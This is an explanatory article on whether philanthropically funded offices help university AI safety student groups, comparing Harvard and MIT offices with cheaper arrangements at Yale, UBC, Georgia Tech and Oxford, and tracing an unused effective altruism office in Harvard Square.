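# Funded offices and co-working spaces for university AI safety groups

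## What a student group's office is meant to do

A university AI safety group is a student club whose members study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many members hope to make a career of reducing those dangers, through work that includes technical research on getting AI systems to behave as intended and policy research on how governments and companies should handle the technology. The clubs are most concerned about catastrophe. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2022 and says it has hundreds of members, calls itself a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". Harvard's group, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), was called the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) when it opened its office. Many such clubs grew out of the student groups of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others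 most. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project that looks for students willing to found new groups, counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States.

A few of these clubs have used philanthropic money to rent offices near campus where members can work, meet and socialise. AISST opened its office in autumn 2022, and MAIA followed in 2023. People have argued since then about whether such offices are worth the rent, mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site. Most of the evidence comes from organisers who ran the offices and so had a stake in the answer.

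### What the groups do, and who pays

Most members join through an introductory fellowship, a weekly reading and discussion course that usually lasts six to ten weeks. MAIA's *Get Involved* describes an eight-week version with no homework, in which sections of about ten people meet with two facilitators over dinner in the MAIA office. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe similar meetings at the group they founded at the University of British Columbia (UBC). That group meets in campus rooms for about an hour of silent reading, then about an hour of discussion.

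People who want to be more involved can apply for membership. AISST, which had around 95 members in 2025, generally expects applicants to have completed a fellowship. Members get weekly meetings on new research, talks by visiting researchers, a weekend workshop each semester and access to the office at all hours.

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes an especially busy term, autumn 2022. In three months the two groups enrolled about 130 people in 13 introductory sections, matched 20 students with research mentors and took 85 people on two retreats. They also ran weekly socials, a forecasting group, and reading groups on policy and on the science of deep learning. More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on this work.

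All this is meant to produce people who go on to work on AI safety. MAIA lists former members at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, at research non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and in government. There is some evidence that student groups in general influence careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of staff at the groups' main funder, reports a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which 82 of the 329 respondents (25%) named a university group, unprompted, among the four biggest influences on them. The funder ran the survey, which may have nudged people towards naming things it had paid for. The answers also mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when AISST's office had only just opened and MAIA had none, so they provide almost no evidence about offices.

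That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made these grants. A student club is rarely a legal entity that can accept a large grant or sign a commercial lease, so the money goes through a non-profit. For the groups at Harvard (AISST) and MIT (MAIA), the non-profit is the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which supports AISST and is MAIA's parent organisation. Open Philanthropy gave CBAI $151,678 to lease AISST's office and $143,751 to rent MAIA's.

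Smaller groups get smaller sums by a different route. In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety ones to Kairos, a non-profit that trains and advises student organisers. Kairos gives each group in its fellowship $500 to start, then funds a budget that the organisers draft with a mentor. A group with no legal entity spends this money through another non-profit, BERI, on a card with a spending cap. Under the old arrangement, organisers received payments into their own bank accounts. Kairos lists event meals, room bookings and merchandise as examples of what the money is for.

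### How a room is supposed to help

The organisers of Yale's effective altruism group, who rented a single room for a semester and then gave it up, wanted an effective altruism version of a mathematics department's lounge. A maths lounge is much like any other room on campus, apart from the extra chalkboards and the department offices down the hall, but mathematicians end up working together there because they expect to find one another.

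Without an office, a student group gets people talking mainly through one-on-one conversations, which organisers arrange, and fellowship discussions, which facilitators lead. Both take up organisers' time, and the one-on-ones also require somebody to work out who should meet whom. In a shared room, members can work that out for themselves. A student who has come in to finish a problem set might overhear an argument about a paper, join it, and learn that a summer research programme is taking applications. An organiser arranging one-on-ones would probably have paired different people.

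Campus rooms are booked in slots, so a discussion that has just become interesting has to stop if another club has the room next. A group with its own room can let the conversation run until people want to go home. The Yale organisers gave this as a reason for renting, and it applied to their leadership meetings as much as to the fellowships.

An office also makes a group easier to run. A group with thirteen weekly sections needs a room, dinner and printed readings for each one. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that holding nearly all of AISST's meetings in the office made operations easy and the atmosphere "professional and legitimate", while MAIA's meetings were scattered around MIT classrooms. That impression matters to students deciding whether a club about human extinction is serious.

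An office also works through friendship, which takes longer. People who work at neighbouring desks for a term get to know each other, and a student may find it easier to take an unusual career seriously when several friends are doing the same. An office can also put newcomers in the same room as people who already do the research. AISST held a weekly social in its office for this purpose, and *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that newer students often credited conversations with professionals for drawing them further in.

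Some of these mechanisms depend on an office more than others. Unplanned conversation needs a place that is open most of the day and has people in it, which a booked classroom probably can't provide. A discussion that runs late only needs a room that nobody has reserved afterwards. AISST's founders were already trying to look professional in spring 2022, before they had an office, with dinner, tidy slides and a fancy meeting room. A group might therefore get a good part of the benefit for much less than the price of a lease, depending on what rooms its university will lend.

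For an office to lead members into AI safety careers, they have to turn up and talk about AI safety while they are there, the talk has to change what they think or can do, and the change has to last until they choose a job. The Yale organisers described the move from interest to a committed career as a complex system in which conversation is one component.

### From a booked classroom to a shared hub

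A group can book classrooms for little or nothing, but somebody has to find the rooms. At UBC, Lucy and Josh decided against making their group an official university club because of the red tape, then struggled all year to get venues that an official club could have booked more easily. They spent most of their budget on food, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars per person for dinner.

The next step up is a regular evening in a borrowed room. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) has advertised a projects group every Thursday from seven to ten in a room at Merton College. People without a project can find one there, along with collaborators, and people already doing research can use the evening for co-working. This provides some of what the maths lounge does for three hours a week, and because the time is fixed, people who come can expect to find others there.

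A group that wants a room all week can rent one, as the Yale group did. The next step up is a full office like those at Harvard and MIT, with space for fellowship sections, socials and desk work, and access for members at any hour.

The most expensive option is a hub that students share with professionals. Trajectory Labs runs one in downtown Toronto, where more than 30 people have access day and night. It hosts community lunches twice a week and charges no membership fee to those admitted. In *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) proposed a much larger space in Harvard Square, with 24 rooms and 36 dedicated desks. They wanted mainly people who already worked on AI safety, policy or security, but also expected some students and professors. Students at a hub can meet experienced people without an organiser having to invite them. But the space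 is mainly for professionals, and its rent reflects their needs.

An AI safety group that rents an office wants members to bring their ordinary work and stay all afternoon. Most student clubs instead need somewhere to meet and store things. At Lamar University in Texas, a staff member planning rooms for student organisations specifically did not want people studying in them. *Student Orgs and Office Spaces* (Morris, 2024), a discussion among student-union staff, suggests that ordinary clubs are moving away from private offices, though a handful of replies is thin evidence of a national trend. Morris started the discussion from the University of Colorado, where use of club offices had fallen over the previous few years. The University of Michigan's union had replaced about 60 small private offices with one shared co-working area open to all of its roughly 1,500 student organisations, partly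 because the old system favoured the few clubs that got a room. Clubs had also been using the offices for storage.

### Cost, optics and effectiveness

Three things need settling in each case: what the office cost, how it looked, and whether it worked.

An office takes money for rent, furniture, snacks and cleaning, but above all it takes organisers' time, which they spend on keys, guests and landlords. In a student group, the person chasing a building manager could often have been leading a discussion or talking to a promising first-year instead.

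Optics means how the spending looks to students, journalists and possible members, whether or not it is worth the money. The same room can look professional to one visitor and extravagant to another, particularly if the club grew out of a movement about using money to help others. Free meals are unusual among clubs at UBC, and Lucy and Josh kept theirs basic, partly to save money and partly to stay close to what other clubs did. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, its guide to recruiting and training people for the field, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns that a bad impression can put people off AI safety, and that the most capable may be the easiest to discourage. It judges such losses to be rare, but admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

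Effectiveness is difficult to judge because it depends on the office's counterfactual effect, meaning what would not have happened without it. 80,000 Hours makes this kind of estimate for BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses. Nearly 1,000 of its former students now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to be there, BlueDot produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The same discount applies to an office. Suppose that ten of the twenty members who work in an office every day later take jobs in AI safety. If nine of the ten would have taken those jobs after working in the library instead, the office produced one career, and the whole rent should be counted as the cost of that career.

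Heavy use of an office doesn't show how much difference the office makes. The members with the most reason to be there on a Sunday are those who already care most about AI safety, and they would have found each other anyway. At AISST, a student normally gets a key only after finishing a fellowship and passing an application, so the regulars have already been selected twice. If they then do better than other students, that selection may explain the whole difference. The Yale organisers said that some of their own regulars would have been just as engaged without the room.

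The same problem exists without an office, as UBC's figures illustrate. After the first and last sessions of their introductory course, Lucy and Josh asked participants how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 to 3.69, but the number of respondents fell from 22 to 16. If the six who dropped out of the survey had initially averaged about 2.7, their absence would account for the entire rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

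A headcount would be less useful than a comparison, such as between the same group before and after it got an office, or between two similar groups of which only one had an office. Even then, the numbers would be small. 80,000 Hours argues that the best people in the field achieve far more than their peers. If so, a half-empty office could still justify its rent through a single conversation that led a very able student to work on AI safety. With a few dozen members a year, an attendance log would be unlikely to show that effect.

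## The Harvard and MIT offices

At the start of autumn 2022, about 15 students from Harvard and MIT were meeting weekly to read papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. By the end of the term they had become two large student groups, AISST at Harvard and MAIA at MIT. In August, Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant to rent and refurbish a temporary space for AISST, which moved in that autumn. MAIA met in MIT classrooms that term and planned to open its own office in February 2023.

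### AISST's first term in the office

The organisers of both groups reviewed the term in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. More than 230 people applied for the introductory fellowship, and about 60 of the 130 or so who enrolled were still attending when the organisers wrote the update. The organisers had planned to spend more time on machine-learning training and research projects, but they spent more on the fellowship than intended because they received more strong applications than they expected.

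AISST's organisers persuaded members to make the office their usual place to work, and put effort into making it fun and convenient. They thought that members talked to one another, and to the fellowship students, much more than they would have without it. This claim rests on the organisers' impressions. AISST had never been this big without an office, so they had no comparable earlier term to check it against.

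They did have MIT to compare it with.

### Why MIT lost more students

AISST at Harvard and MAIA at MIT ran the same introductory course in the same term, a couple of miles apart. Both recruited through friends and mailing lists for advanced classes, and nearly all their facilitators had done research on the topic they taught. Only AISST had an office, and the organisers reported "significantly higher attrition rates" in the MIT programmes.

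They suggested four possible reasons: MAIA lacked an office, it started later in the term, fewer groups of friends joined together, and MIT students may have disliked the reading-group format. Any of these could be the cause. A course that starts late runs into exams sooner, and students who don't know anyone in their section have less reason to keep attending.

Because the only two groups differed in all four ways at once, the attendance figures can't show how much the late start, the classrooms or either of the other causes mattered. The organisers also described a fifth difference, which was that MAIA neglected advanced meetings for its keenest members until late in the term. They thought this had held back the sort of community that formed at Harvard.

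Some of these causes may overlap. Students who stay in an office after a discussion can become friends and encourage each other to keep coming, so the lack of an office could partly explain the weak friendships at MIT. But the organisers were talking about friends who took part together, and many of those friendships probably began before anyone had seen the office.

The organisers published one retention figure for the whole fellowship and none for each university. If the 130 students were split evenly and MIT kept 20 of its 65, Harvard would have kept 40 of its 65, losing more than a third despite the office. The students also didn't drop out independently. If two popular members of a section leave, several others may follow, so the comparison has closer to 13 independent data points, one for each section, than 130.

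The organisers also ran two weekly fellowships on AI governance that term, and 14 of the 15 people who started were still attending at the end. A commenter guessed that most of them were already interested in the subject. If so, who signs up can matter to retention at least as much as where they meet. The introductory course at both universities left many students' favourite material, on how to work out what is happening inside a neural network, until weeks seven and eight, after many of their classmates had left.

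The organisers' strongest claim about the office was that MAIA "suffered substantially" without one, for reasons of logistics and atmosphere. They were more cautious about attrition, listing the lack of an office as one of several things that might have contributed. In the summary at the top of the review, they blamed MAIA's poor retention on the late start and didn't mention the office.

They also had a stake in the answer, since they ran both groups and had listed setting up an office for MAIA first among their priorities for the coming months. Linking low attendance at MIT to the lack of an office could help persuade a funder. I don't think this makes the review worthless, since people writing a sales pitch would probably have left out the other three explanations. But "suffered substantially" is the judgment of people who had already decided to get a second office.

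The next term, when MAIA was due to have its own space, offered a better test. Changes made at both groups, such as a revised curriculum, should have affected both, so a much bigger improvement at MAIA would have been evidence that the office helped. But the organisers said they would try to fix all four suspected causes at once. If AISST had kept 60% of its students in both terms while MAIA went from 30% to 50%, the extra 20 points could have come from the office, the earlier start, more friends signing up together, or a format that MIT students liked better.

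In 2026 MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) counted more than 300 active members, over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace, and 43 papers by members and alumni. That is impressive growth for a group that was new in 2022, but a group can grow while losing most of each intake if enough new people apply. Public interest in AI also rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, shortly before MAIA was due to move in. One of the four explanations looks weaker now, because MAIA still runs its fellowship as a reading group. Its organisers evidently concluded that the format could work at MIT.

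### What the offices cost

Open Philanthropy made three grants for office space alone, totaling $545,429. The first, $250,000 for AISST in August 2022, went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. The other two, for MAIA's rent and AISST's next lease, went to CBAI, which started operating in late 2022 and received all the later grants.

| Date | Group | Amount | Stated purpose |
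|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | AISST | $250,000 | One year's rent and refurbishment |
| Early 2023 | MAIA | $143,751 | Office rent |
| March 2023 | CBAI, including both groups | $387,741 | Outreach and education |
| Later in 2023 | AISST | $151,678 | Office lease |
| November 2023 | AISST | $550,000 | Education and outreach |
| December 2023 | MAIA | $612,470 | Operating costs and office space |
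| October 2024 | AISST and MAIA | $1,170,000 | Operating costs |

The records of the larger grants are much vaguer about rent. Open Philanthropy's $387,741 grant supported CBAI's own programmes as well as the student groups. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, a compilation of grant records, dates it to March 2023. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, describes the November 2023 grant in its notice *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* as money for education and outreach, and doesn't mention rent. Of the last three grants, Good Ventures lists office space only for the one to MAIA a month later. The $1.17 million it recorded for October 2024 was for both groups' operating costs, which would normally include rent.

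CBAI also received money for work that had little to do with the offices, so its total funding is much higher than what the offices cost. According to Longterm Wiki, it received $284,629 in January 2023 for machine-learning bootcamps and a student research programme, and $140,000 in May 2025 for a conference that AISST members ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

The cost of the office is easiest to calculate for the first grant, because Open Philanthropy specified one office for one year. It was $20,833 a month. *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*, a March 2023 article by Nyandoro in the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson, reported that the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT. At that size, the office cost $7,143 per member for the year, or $595 a month.

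But 35 is a poor measure of how many people used the office. It leaves out guests at the socials and roughly 50 students who were taking the fellowship that term. Including the students brings the cost down to $245 a month per person, but it counts someone who comes for a two-hour discussion the same as someone who works there every day. Fifty students who each come for two hours a week use the office for 100 hours in total, the same as ten members who each come for ten hours. Some of the 35 also probably came rarely. If only 15 were regulars, the office cost $1,389 a month for each of them.

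Some of the $250,000 also paid for refurbishment, which a group doesn't have to repeat every year, so the two grants from 2023 may be a better guide to the running cost. Open Philanthropy gave no period for either, but if each covered a year, AISST's office cost about $12,600 a month and MAIA's about $12,000. AISST's monthly cost for each of its 35 members would then fall to about $360. All these figures assume that each group spent its whole grant.

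None of them includes the work of running an office. Three people gave AISST significant help just to open the first office. By 2026 the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) was hiring staff for this work. Its *Sites Manager* advert, for a job starting in September 2026, offers $84,000 to $90,000 a year for looking after three offices in Harvard Square. The duties include fixing the WiFi, restocking snacks, watering plants and settling disagreements with other tenants. CBAI didn't specify whether AISST's office is one of the three. Split evenly, the salary comes to $28,000 to $30,000 per office, or close to a fifth of the 2023 lease grant. Early in 2026 CBAI also advertised a job of 20 to 25 hours a week that combined office operations with events for the student groups and its own research programmes.

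The rent doesn't seem to have drawn much reaction on campus at first. Nyandoro's short, friendly article described AISST's research and reading groups and quoted its leaders on the dangers of AI, but didn't mention the office or its cost. One article is weak evidence of what other students thought. People within effective altruism did argue about spending on space, but mostly about a separate, multi-million-dollar project nearby.

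### What the renewed funding shows

Open Philanthropy described AISST's first office as temporary and paid for one year, so it could easily have stopped then. It went on to pay for another lease, for rent at MIT, and then for the much larger grants to both groups. The last three grants in the table total $2,332,470, more than four times the amount for office space alone.

The second lease is decent evidence that the funder thought the groups were doing well. Its staff had presumably heard how the first year went, and they would probably have spent the money elsewhere if the office had stood empty or embarrassed them.

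The renewals are much weaker evidence that the offices changed anyone's career. Open Philanthropy published a sentence or two about each grant, with no assessment of the office. It funded MAIA's rent in early 2023, after AISST had been in its office for only a few months. Hardly any of the new students could have chosen a career by then, so the decision must have rested on things like attendance, atmosphere, and organisers' reports, and some of this evidence came from the people asking for the money.

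The larger grants have a different problem, because they paid for offices along with everything else. The lease is a small part of the total, so a funder that thinks highly of a group's fellowship and retreats may keep paying for a mediocre office for years without asking whether it is worth the rent.

A more informative test would be to offer a group the rent as cash and see whether its organisers still chose an office. The October 2024 grant may come close to this, since it was for general operating costs and both groups still had offices in 2026. If the organisers were free to spend that money on more mentors or another retreat, they evidently thought the offices were worth more. But organisers are among the heaviest users of an office and may value it partly because it is a pleasant place to work.

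### The offices in 2025 and 2026

AISST's office is now in Harvard Square. Its technical course meets there weekly for two hours over lunch or dinner, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, which invited applications for spring 2026. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* describes the same arrangement for the policy course, which has drawn students from Harvard's law, business and government schools as well as the undergraduate college. Most people on the technical course come from Harvard, but AISST sometimes accepts students from other nearby universities, and professionals can apply too.

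Other people use the office when term is over. In July 2025 Nottingham, a summer research fellow at CBAI, invited members of a Boston effective altruism mailing list to a reading group there, and expected most attendees to be other CBAI fellows (Nottingham, 2025, *ML Paper Reading Group (for those interested from EA dinner)*). Students are often away in summer while the rent usually continues, so lending the office to a research programme gets more use out of the same lease. It also makes AISST's cost per member harder to calculate, because some of the benefit goes to people who aren't members.

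MAIA's office is in Kendall Square, beside the MIT campus. The fellowship meets there in term time and moves online in summer, with sections of about six. Members can use the office day and night. They also get computing power for research, small-group discussions with visiting researchers, and technical courses with paid teaching assistants.

Students at other universities and independent researchers can also apply for membership if they live in the Boston area and have either completed the fellowship or gained similar experience. The application takes about an hour, and MAIA's board decides each case individually. The office could make more difference to an independent researcher, who may have nowhere else to work alongside people in the field, than to an MIT student with a desk in a laboratory. MAIA's 300 active members can't all regularly use an ordinary office, so dividing the rent by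 300 would greatly understate the cost per regular user.

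## Cheaper models: one rented room at Yale, and groups that use campus rooms

Before AISST opened its office, Yale's effective altruism group rented a room for a semester and decided not to continue. Its members cared about many causes besides AI, so the trial is only an indirect test of an office for AI safety students. But it cost far less than the offices at Harvard and MIT, and one of its two managers wrote up the results in August 2022, including what went wrong. The manager had some reason to defend an office they had spent a semester running, which makes their unfavourable verdict more credible.

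### The Yale trial

The organisers treated the room as a cheap test of whether a common space would get members talking to each other more. They thought a semester would be long enough to tell, so they rented from a company that made it easy to start and stop instead of signing a year's lease. The room came with desks and good chairs, so they wouldn't have furniture to get rid of if the test failed. This part of the plan went well.

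The location was worse. Members had already complained about walking to socials at the group's shared house, about 14 minutes from the centre of campus. The office was only eight minutes away, but it was off campus in an inconvenient direction, and some students didn't feel safe in the area at night. It was a single, fairly small room in a large building full of companies. Getting visitors in was harder than it should have been because the organisers had talked to the staff on their floor but not to the building's security guards.

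The group held leadership meetings, discussion dinners and a few workshops in the office. Four discussion groups met in a shared room on the same floor, which left the office free for other members, who mostly wanted somewhere to study. The organisers posted a weekly schedule so people would know when others would be there, and tried to have one of the group's leaders there at all times. On Sunday mornings one of them brought bagels and announced it on Slack.

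Rent for the Yale room was about $2,500 a month. With about $2,400 in other expenses, a four-month term cost about $12,400. One manager spent about four hours a week on the office and the other about one, which comes to about 80 hours over a 16-week term, plus extra time at the start of the semester. The monthly rent was about a fifth of AISST's under its 2023 lease, if that lease ran for a year.

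### Why the organisers gave it up

Far fewer people used the room than the organisers had hoped. The few regulars became friends over the semester, but they weren't especially focused on the group's ideas, and lively conversations about effective altruism were rare. The dinners drew plenty of people, though the manager suspected that a room on campus would have drawn more. Newcomers rarely stayed after dinner.

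The office had some benefits, as discussion groups sometimes ran past their scheduled end and the leaders had an especially productive strategy debate. But the manager thought that one-on-one conversations or starting a forecasting group would have done more per hour for members' engagement than running the office.

The organisers' 80 hours look cheap next to the rent. They would be worth $2,000 to $2,560 at the $25 to $32 an hour that Open Philanthropy later used to calculate stipends for graduate organisers in the United States. But a student group usually can't buy more hours from its best organisers at that rate, because they also have degrees to finish. If one-on-ones were the better use of those hours, even a free room would have been a poor choice, unless it took less work to run. The view that one-on-ones were better is an experienced organiser's judgment rather than a measurement,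 because the organisers didn't publish a count of visitors or conversations and never spent a comparable semester on one-on-ones instead.

Some of the organisers had also worried about how having an office would look. They saw no damage to the group's reputation on campus, but news of the office mostly stayed inside the group, so most Yale students never had the chance to object. Their experience is therefore weak reassurance for a group whose office is well known. The write-up advises groups to explain why they think an office is worth the money.

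### How much the location explains

Most of the organisers' advice is about choosing a better room. They wanted one less than eight minutes from the centre of campus, near places where students already spend time, and preferably one the group had to itself. They recommended at least two rooms, so that a conversation doesn't stop other people working, and would have spent more on rugs, blankets and better lighting. They also advised agreeing access with everyone who controls the doors, providing snacks and fresh fruit, and making sure members know when others are in.

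Distance can't be the whole explanation, because Yale's maths lounge was also eight minutes from the centre. But mathematicians had other reasons to be nearby, while students had to make a special trip to the effective altruism office and might find nobody there. People don't enjoy working alone in an out-of-the-way room, so a room that starts with few visitors tends to go on having few. A more central office might have drawn enough people to overcome this. One commenter remembered the same reluctance to leave campus at Princeton, but thought it wouldn't be a problem at New York University.

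Location is a worse explanation for why the students who did come didn't talk much about effective altruism. They saw each other regularly, but possibly didn't talk about it because they had come to study. AISST's organisers, who praised their office's location in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, thought that members there did talk more. An AI safety group may also find it easier to get members talking, since they are more likely to be working on related problems.

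The trial is therefore good evidence against renting an inconvenient room for a group with few likely regulars, but much weaker evidence against offices in general. Some fixes, such as talking to the guards, cost almost nothing. A central location and a second room would probably have cost a lot more than $2,500 a month, so the group would have needed a larger benefit to justify them.

### What other groups credit

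In summer 2024, organisers from 13 AI safety groups pooled their views on what works. After a call in June, seven groups wrote about their experiences separately, to make them less likely to copy one another's opinions. In August, around 15 organisers at a workshop voted on 21 claims and discussed eight of them.

None of the 21 claims was about offices. The organisers voted 9 to 2 that students should do the reading during fellowship sessions, although many of the groups, perhaps most, still set it as homework. They unanimously supported socials every week or two. They recommended food, printed readings and smooth logistics to keep people coming to introductory courses. A group can do all of this in borrowed rooms, though reading during sessions means booking them for longer.

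A group could split the rent and fill more desks by sharing a room with the university's effective altruism club, but the organisers voted 9 to 3.5 against the claim that it is fine to run socials or co-working sessions jointly with that club. Some worried that students curious about AI safety stay away because of the association with effective altruism, and vice versa. These are the pooled opinions of about 15 people, so the totals can't show whether organisers with offices disagreed with the rest.

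*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, describes 2024–25 at Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, where they were organisers. They don't mention an office. The group received over 160 applications for its introductory fellowship and ran 16 sections of six to eight students, so roughly 96 to 128 people took part. Fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, or about 25 people at most. Even so, over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had come through the fellowship. Yixiong and Parv recommend paying facilitators to attract good ones, advertising on mailing lists for particular degrees, and having something ready for students to do as soon as the fellowship ends.

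The following year went much better. Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported that more than 15 members had gone on to paid fellowships and full-time roles, and called one-on-ones "probably your most underused tool". Its leaders have about four a week with new people. The Yale managers could have held roughly as many in the five hours a week they spent on their room. The Georgia Tech organisers traced three success stories to such conversations. In one, a student joined the organising team after a Tuesday night dinner, and he is now chief of staff at METR. But they also said that almost everyone who did well had shown an early interest in AI safety. Some of these people might have entered the field without the conversations.

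The Georgia Tech group also now has a dedicated conference room for co-working and fellowship sessions. Its organisers got the room through one-on-one meetings with about eight professors they hadn't worked with before. A professor's goodwill may be harder to get than a grant, and the university could presumably take the room back, but the group uses it rent-free and doesn't have to deal with a commercial landlord.

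The UBC group is a clearer example of doing without an office. Lucy and Josh accepted 32 of the 58 people who applied for their first introductory course. They thought retention was strong compared with what they had heard from other groups, and suggested that free meals might be the reason. Their group also ran a demanding technical course for 15 students, who met for four hours on Thursday evenings over seven weeks. Few dropped out, and the facilitator thought food was probably the most important factor. He booked one room for questions and another for quiet work, similar to what the Yale organisers wished they had rented.

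Georgia Tech tried similar material with about 40 people in groups that offered mentoring only on request, and only two of those people still work with the organisation. This suggests that students do better with difficult material when they regularly work on it in the same place, though one long booking a week may be enough. The UBC students also had a doctoral student on hand to answer questions, which alone could explain the difference.

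About seven former participants in the UBC group now work on AI safety. Josh had expected more members to be pursuing such careers, given how many people had come. He thinks the reasons may include competition for jobs, a shortage of interested professors at UBC and the lack of a significant AI safety organisation in Vancouver. An office would do little about any of these. Lucy and Josh do recommend occasional co-working sessions, where members work on their own projects or fellowship applications, because these can make working on AI safety feel normal within a group.

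The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) uses university rooms for its weekly projects evening, but it has also had access to an office. It has held the evening in the computer science department, with pizza and project ideas provided, as well as in the room at Merton College. Good Ventures lists two grants to the group, totalling £23,575 (about $30,520), for access fees at a shared office in Oxford. Open Philanthropy put one of them at £14,500. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trajan House current goals and updates* also lists OAISI among the organisations whose people have space at Trajan House, an office in central Oxford, but the grant notices don't specify which building the fees were for.

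Paying for access to somebody else's office avoids much of the work that put the Yale organisers off, because the operator deals with the landlord, the doors and the furniture. Other tenants also use the office, so it isn't empty when the students are in lectures. But the group has less control, and may not be able to bring in a whole fellowship section whenever it likes.

### What organisers can get in grants

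In 2025, shortly before it passed most of this work to Kairos, Open Philanthropy said that requests for group expenses commonly ranged from $2,000 to $10,000 a year, though some larger groups needed more. Groups could spend the money on food, supplies, promotional materials and venue hire. Kairos said it would fund groups at similar levels. One term of the Yale room, at $12,400, would have exceeded the top of that yearly range.

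Food is much cheaper than rent. If all 32 students on UBC's first course had come to all seven sessions, their dinners, at 13 Canadian dollars each, would have cost 2,912 Canadian dollars in total, less than one month's rent at Yale.

Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduate organisers in January 2025. It continued to offer stipends to graduate students, at £18 to £23 an hour in Britain, and Kairos now pays some graduate organisers too. An undergraduate who spends four hours a week looking after an office would therefore get no pay from these programmes.

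Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, the form for experienced organisers seeking funding for spring 2026, has tick boxes for speakers, reading groups, meals, travel, computing, workshop materials and marketing, but none for an office. Applicants can write in other expenses. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) describes similar support for new organisers, with computing, speaker events and pizza as examples. A group that wants a lease will probably need a separate grant like those AISST and MAIA received.

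### Short timelines

Some organisers think groups should change how they spend money because powerful AI may arrive soon. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, written in 2025, argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely, so groups have limited time to recruit people to the field. The post cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for AI reaching that level was 2027.

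The recommendation is to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years, and to favour small gatherings of well-informed people over large events. Counting from early 2025, that period ends by about the start of 2028, before a student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. Yixiong and Parv similarly planned to spend less time teaching skills to new undergraduates at Georgia Tech and more time on graduate students, partly because of timelines.

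A commenter on *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* disagreed with the focus on graduate students, replying that people with little experience have often produced some of the best work and that undergraduates will often look more promising even over two years. An organiser at the University of Chicago, responding to Yixiong and Parv, objected for a different reason. The organiser argued that a beginner probably needs at least three years to get a job at a good research organisation, but that student groups have much more influence if powerful AI is five or more years away, so it makes sense for them to plan for that case. The organiser admitted some bias, having always thought short timelines less likely than most other organisers do.

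None of these writers applies the argument to leases. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* comes closest, advising people doing full-time research not to give up any of it to do more organising, which would presumably include managing an office.

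## The Harvard Square co-working project and the argument over spending

In August 2022, the same month it funded AISST's first office, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant about 35 times as large for another office in Harvard Square. The $8,875,000 was for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to lease a co-working space for five years and refurbish it. The space was meant for around 50 people working at organisations connected to effective altruism or on related projects, so the grant came to about $35,500 per person per year. CEA had the office built but seems never to have opened it.

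### What happened to the office

The project's managers had announced it that May. *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office* (Ahmid and Michel, 2022) described two sections, probably on different floors. One would be for student outreach, with event space, meeting rooms for students from Harvard and nearby universities, and offices for full-time outreach staff. The other would hold about 40 professionals. The managers were also considering a semester-long fellowship for people who would work in the office and talk to students.

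The site was less than five minutes' walk from most Harvard undergraduate residences, so it would have avoided the Yale room's location problem. Ahmid and Michel also mentioned direct flights from Boston to Nassau, in the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was then based. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged billions of dollars to the movement's causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November.

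Ahmid and Michel expected to open the space in the first half of 2023. A reader asked for news in January and March 2023 and got no public reply. When he asked again in June 2024, Ahmid answered that the project "didn't pan out, unfortunately".

By then the building work was probably finished. *Effective Ventures Harvard Square Renovation*, a page by the design firm Corgan, has photographs of the completed office, which joined parts of three historic buildings with floors at different heights. It had a large café for events, a podcast studio, a meditation room and a sofa in the style of a conversation pit. The office was in the Abbot, a renovated 1908 building at the centre of the square, according to Columbia Construction's *Centre for Effective Altruism*.

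An unnamed tenant offered to sublet 16,821 square feet of the Abbot, "brand new" and with all the furniture, in a listing dated 31 October 2024 (LoopNet, *The Abbot*). The tenant was almost certainly CEA, because the landlord's floor plans (Regency Centers, *The Abbot*, 2026) show CEA with exactly that area, though on the fourth floor rather than the third, as in the listing.

Those plans date from March 2026, so CEA apparently still held the lease nearly a year and a half after the office went on the market. JLL's sales particulars for the whole building, *The Abbot*, support this, because they put the vacant space that month at just over 17,700 square feet, which is the total for the other empty units without CEA's. CEA's lease runs until 3 August 2027, according to Cityfeet's *18-24 Brattle St*. Unless CEA has found a subtenant, it has probably been paying rent on an empty office.

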